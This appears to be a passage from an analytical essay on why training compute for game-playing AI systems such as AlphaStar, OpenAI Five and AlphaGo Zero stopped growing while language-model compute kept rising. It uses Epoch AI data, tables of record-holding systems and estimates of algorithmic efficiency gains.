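DeepMind considered its goal for StarCraft II met in October 2019, according to Scientific American. Its system, AlphaStar, had won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players but could not beat the best player in the world. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, said the game was nowhere near solved. DeepMind therefore had room to improve AlphaStar, but Epoch AI lists no later StarCraft system.

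OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it expected the game to be a good testbed for general-purpose AI, and later also valued it as a way to let the public experience the technology. When it retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019, it said it would continue its Dota research. It had found no fundamental limit on performance, and had learned that the problem required more scale rather than the new algorithms it had expected. But the list has no OpenAI game system after the two Dota entries of December 2019.

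None of these announcements mentions cost or lack of revenue as a reason for stopping. That is only weak evidence against a financial motive, since companies rarely discuss such reasons in public.

### How continuous the effort was

A project's compute could grow very quickly while the project was running. OpenAI Five had used 800 petaflop/s-days, or 6.9 × 10²² FLOP, by April 2019. OpenAI's Dota compute had grown by a factor of about 17 per year since its one-on-one system of August 2017, much faster than compute for frontier models. OpenAI was clearly making a systematic push during those 20 months.

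But few developers could continue the work when a project ended. DeepMind built or helped build 16 of the 24 systems labelled as games in Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI built three. All five games systems trained with more than 10²² FLOP came from these two companies. In language, at least ten organisations had trained models above that level by the end of 2021, so if one had lost interest, the others could have continued the trend.

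The game systems are also unevenly spread over time. Fifteen of the 24 appeared between 2017 and 2019. The list has none from 2020, compared with 21 language models and three vision models. Sevilla and colleagues mention the global chip shortage of 2020–2022 as a possible reason for slower growth among the largest models, but a shortage would have affected language as well. The list may lack some smaller game research, but probably not very large systems.

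These data are better evidence that games research lacked continuity than the cost estimates are that it lacked money. Because there were so few developers, the trend in games depended heavily on which game DeepMind or OpenAI chose next.

### Whether the largest experiments moved between domains

In an online discussion of the 2021 parameter counts, a commenter suggested that the field's largest experiments had moved from vision (2012–2015) to games (2015–2019) and then to language, while total compute continued on one trend. The move to language could explain why parameter counts suddenly rose around 2018. Game systems have few parameters for the compute they use, so a move from games to language would make the largest models much bigger even if their compute grew at the usual rate.

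The next table tests the suggestion against the record-holders in Epoch AI's list, starting in June 2012.

| Period | Domain with the record | Systems | Months | Record at end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2012–Jan 2013 | Vision | Dropout (ImageNet), Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | 7 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Jan 2013–Jun 2014 | Language | DistBelief NNLM | 17 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Jun–Sep 2014 | Vision | SPPNet, VGG19, VGG16 | 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
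| Sep 2014–Oct 2015 | Language | Seq2Seq LSTM, SNM-skip | 13 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Oct 2015–Sep 2016 | Games | AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee | 12 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Sep 2016–May 2018 | Language | GNMT | 19 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| May 2018–Sep 2019 | Vision | ResNeXt-101 | 17 | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| Sep–Oct 2019 | Language | Megatron-BERT, T5-11B | 1 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Oct 2019–May 2020 | Games | AlphaStar | 7 | 1.1 × 10²³ |

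GPT-3 took the record in May 2020, and language or multimodal models have held it ever since.

On these figures, the largest experiments did not move between areas in the suggested order. Vision held the record for only 10 of the 40 months before AlphaGo, and language held it for the other 30. Games held it for 19 of the 56 months between AlphaGo and GPT-3, and for the last four of those months Google's chatbot Meena matched AlphaStar to the precision of the list.

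However, total compute grew fairly smoothly. Each time the record passed to another domain, it rose by a factor of 1.3 to 4.7, and some of the increases within a single domain were at least as large.

Including self-play changes both results. AlphaGo Zero then holds the record from October 2017 until GPT-3, so games lead for 43 of the 56 months, much as the commenter suggested. But the record also jumps by a factor of 24 to 45 when AlphaGo Zero appears, then stays flat for more than two and a half years. The trend is therefore continuous only if self-play is excluded, in which case games no longer lead for most of the period.

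The suggestion fits individual companies better. OpenAI Five used 35 times as much compute as GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. GPT-3 then used nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five. DeepMind's largest listed systems played games until December 2021, when it published the language model Gopher two days after Student of Games. Gopher used 17 times as much compute. Both companies had moved their largest experiments from games to language, and because they had built all the largest game systems, no other developer was already working on games at that scale.

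### Better algorithms and lower compute needs

Training compute can also stop growing because developers need less of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measure this with "effective compute", the amount that a model would have needed with the methods of an earlier reference year. If training compute grows by *s* OOM a year and better methods save *r* OOM a year, effective compute grows by

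$$e = s + r$$

Even if training compute is constant, so that *s* = 0, effective compute still grows at the rate *r* and systems keep improving.

Ho and colleagues used more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. A halving time of eight months means *r* is 0.45 OOM a year. In Connect Four, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, the same rate of improvement would add about 100 points a year without any increase in training compute.

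The next table compares this rate with estimates for other domains. Ho and colleagues cite the vision and reinforcement learning figures from earlier studies. The poker figure is calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimates, and the Go figure from Eric Jang's estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

| Domain | What fell | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Compute for a given performance | 8 |
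| Vision | Compute for a given performance | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience for a given performance | 5–18 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to KataGo | Compute for a strong player, 40-fold | 3–7 |
| Poker, Libratus to Pluribus | Compute to beat professionals, 8,300-fold | Under 2 |

The growth rates for vision and language are too close to tell apart, given the wide interval for language. The figure for reinforcement learning measures experience instead of compute, though the two are closely related in systems like AlphaZero, where generating games takes nearly all the compute.

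The figures for Go and poker each compare two systems and are less reliable as general rates. The Go figure assumes that Jang's 40-fold reduction is relative to AlphaGo Zero, and its range comes from the two dates given for KataGo, February 2019 in the list and 2020 in Jang. Jang is also not certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. The reduction in poker was far greater than the factor of seven expected from 23 months of progress at the language rate.

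Go research has since become even cheaper. Jang said that work that once took DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute, thanks to AI coding tools.

If developers only want to match a fixed level of play, effective compute stays constant and training compute falls by *r* each year. If *r* is the same as in language, training compute falls by 0.45 OOM a year, close to the 0.40 OOM annual decline for Go systems in Epoch AI's list. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because some of the Go figures seem to leave out self-play.

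Better algorithms alone cannot explain why games differ from language, because language models also became more efficient and their training compute still grew rapidly. Extrapolating the trend in their data, Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They caution that no gain as large as 10,000-fold appears directly in their data. Language developers could have used the more efficient algorithms to train equally good models with less compute, but they mostly trained better ones.

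OpenAI kept adding compute in Dota 2 because it wanted a stronger team, whereas KataGo and Pluribus reached a high standard of play with much less compute. Efficiency gains flatten the compute trend only when developers see little value in further improvement. These gains help explain why some later systems used so little compute, but the lack of sustained effort explains why nobody used the same methods in a much larger run.

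### Reinforcement learning after the game projects

The large game systems learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. Developers now also use this method to train general language models, for example on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. By 2019, OpenAI had applied its Dota training system to a robot hand and said that the technology would continue to drive its work.

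Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base a month later, at 4.0 × 10²⁴. The difference of roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP comes largely from reinforcement learning. It is about 15% of R1's total, but more than five times AlphaStar's compute and at least twice AlphaGo Zero's with self-play included.

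Newer models may have used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Grok 4's listed compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP higher than that of its predecessor, Grok 3. If xAI used even a tenth of that difference for reinforcement learning, that would be more than 100 times as much as AlphaStar used. But the list gives only one total per model, and the difference between two totals may not include all the reinforcement learning. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B has the same listed compute as Qwen2.5-32B, the model it builds on, so Epoch AI may not have counted its reinforcement learning.

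Language models are also trained differently from the Go systems. In Go, tree search gives the network a target for every move. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens before it receives a reward, and basic reinforcement learning methods then have to determine which tokens led to the right answer.

Large-scale reinforcement learning has returned, but mostly outside games. Epoch AI labels DeepSeek-R1 as a language model, so even a huge increase in its reinforcement learning compute would not change the games trend. DeepMind and OpenAI had both presented games as a way to develop general methods. Now that developers can apply such methods directly to tasks that customers pay for, they have less reason to test them in games first.
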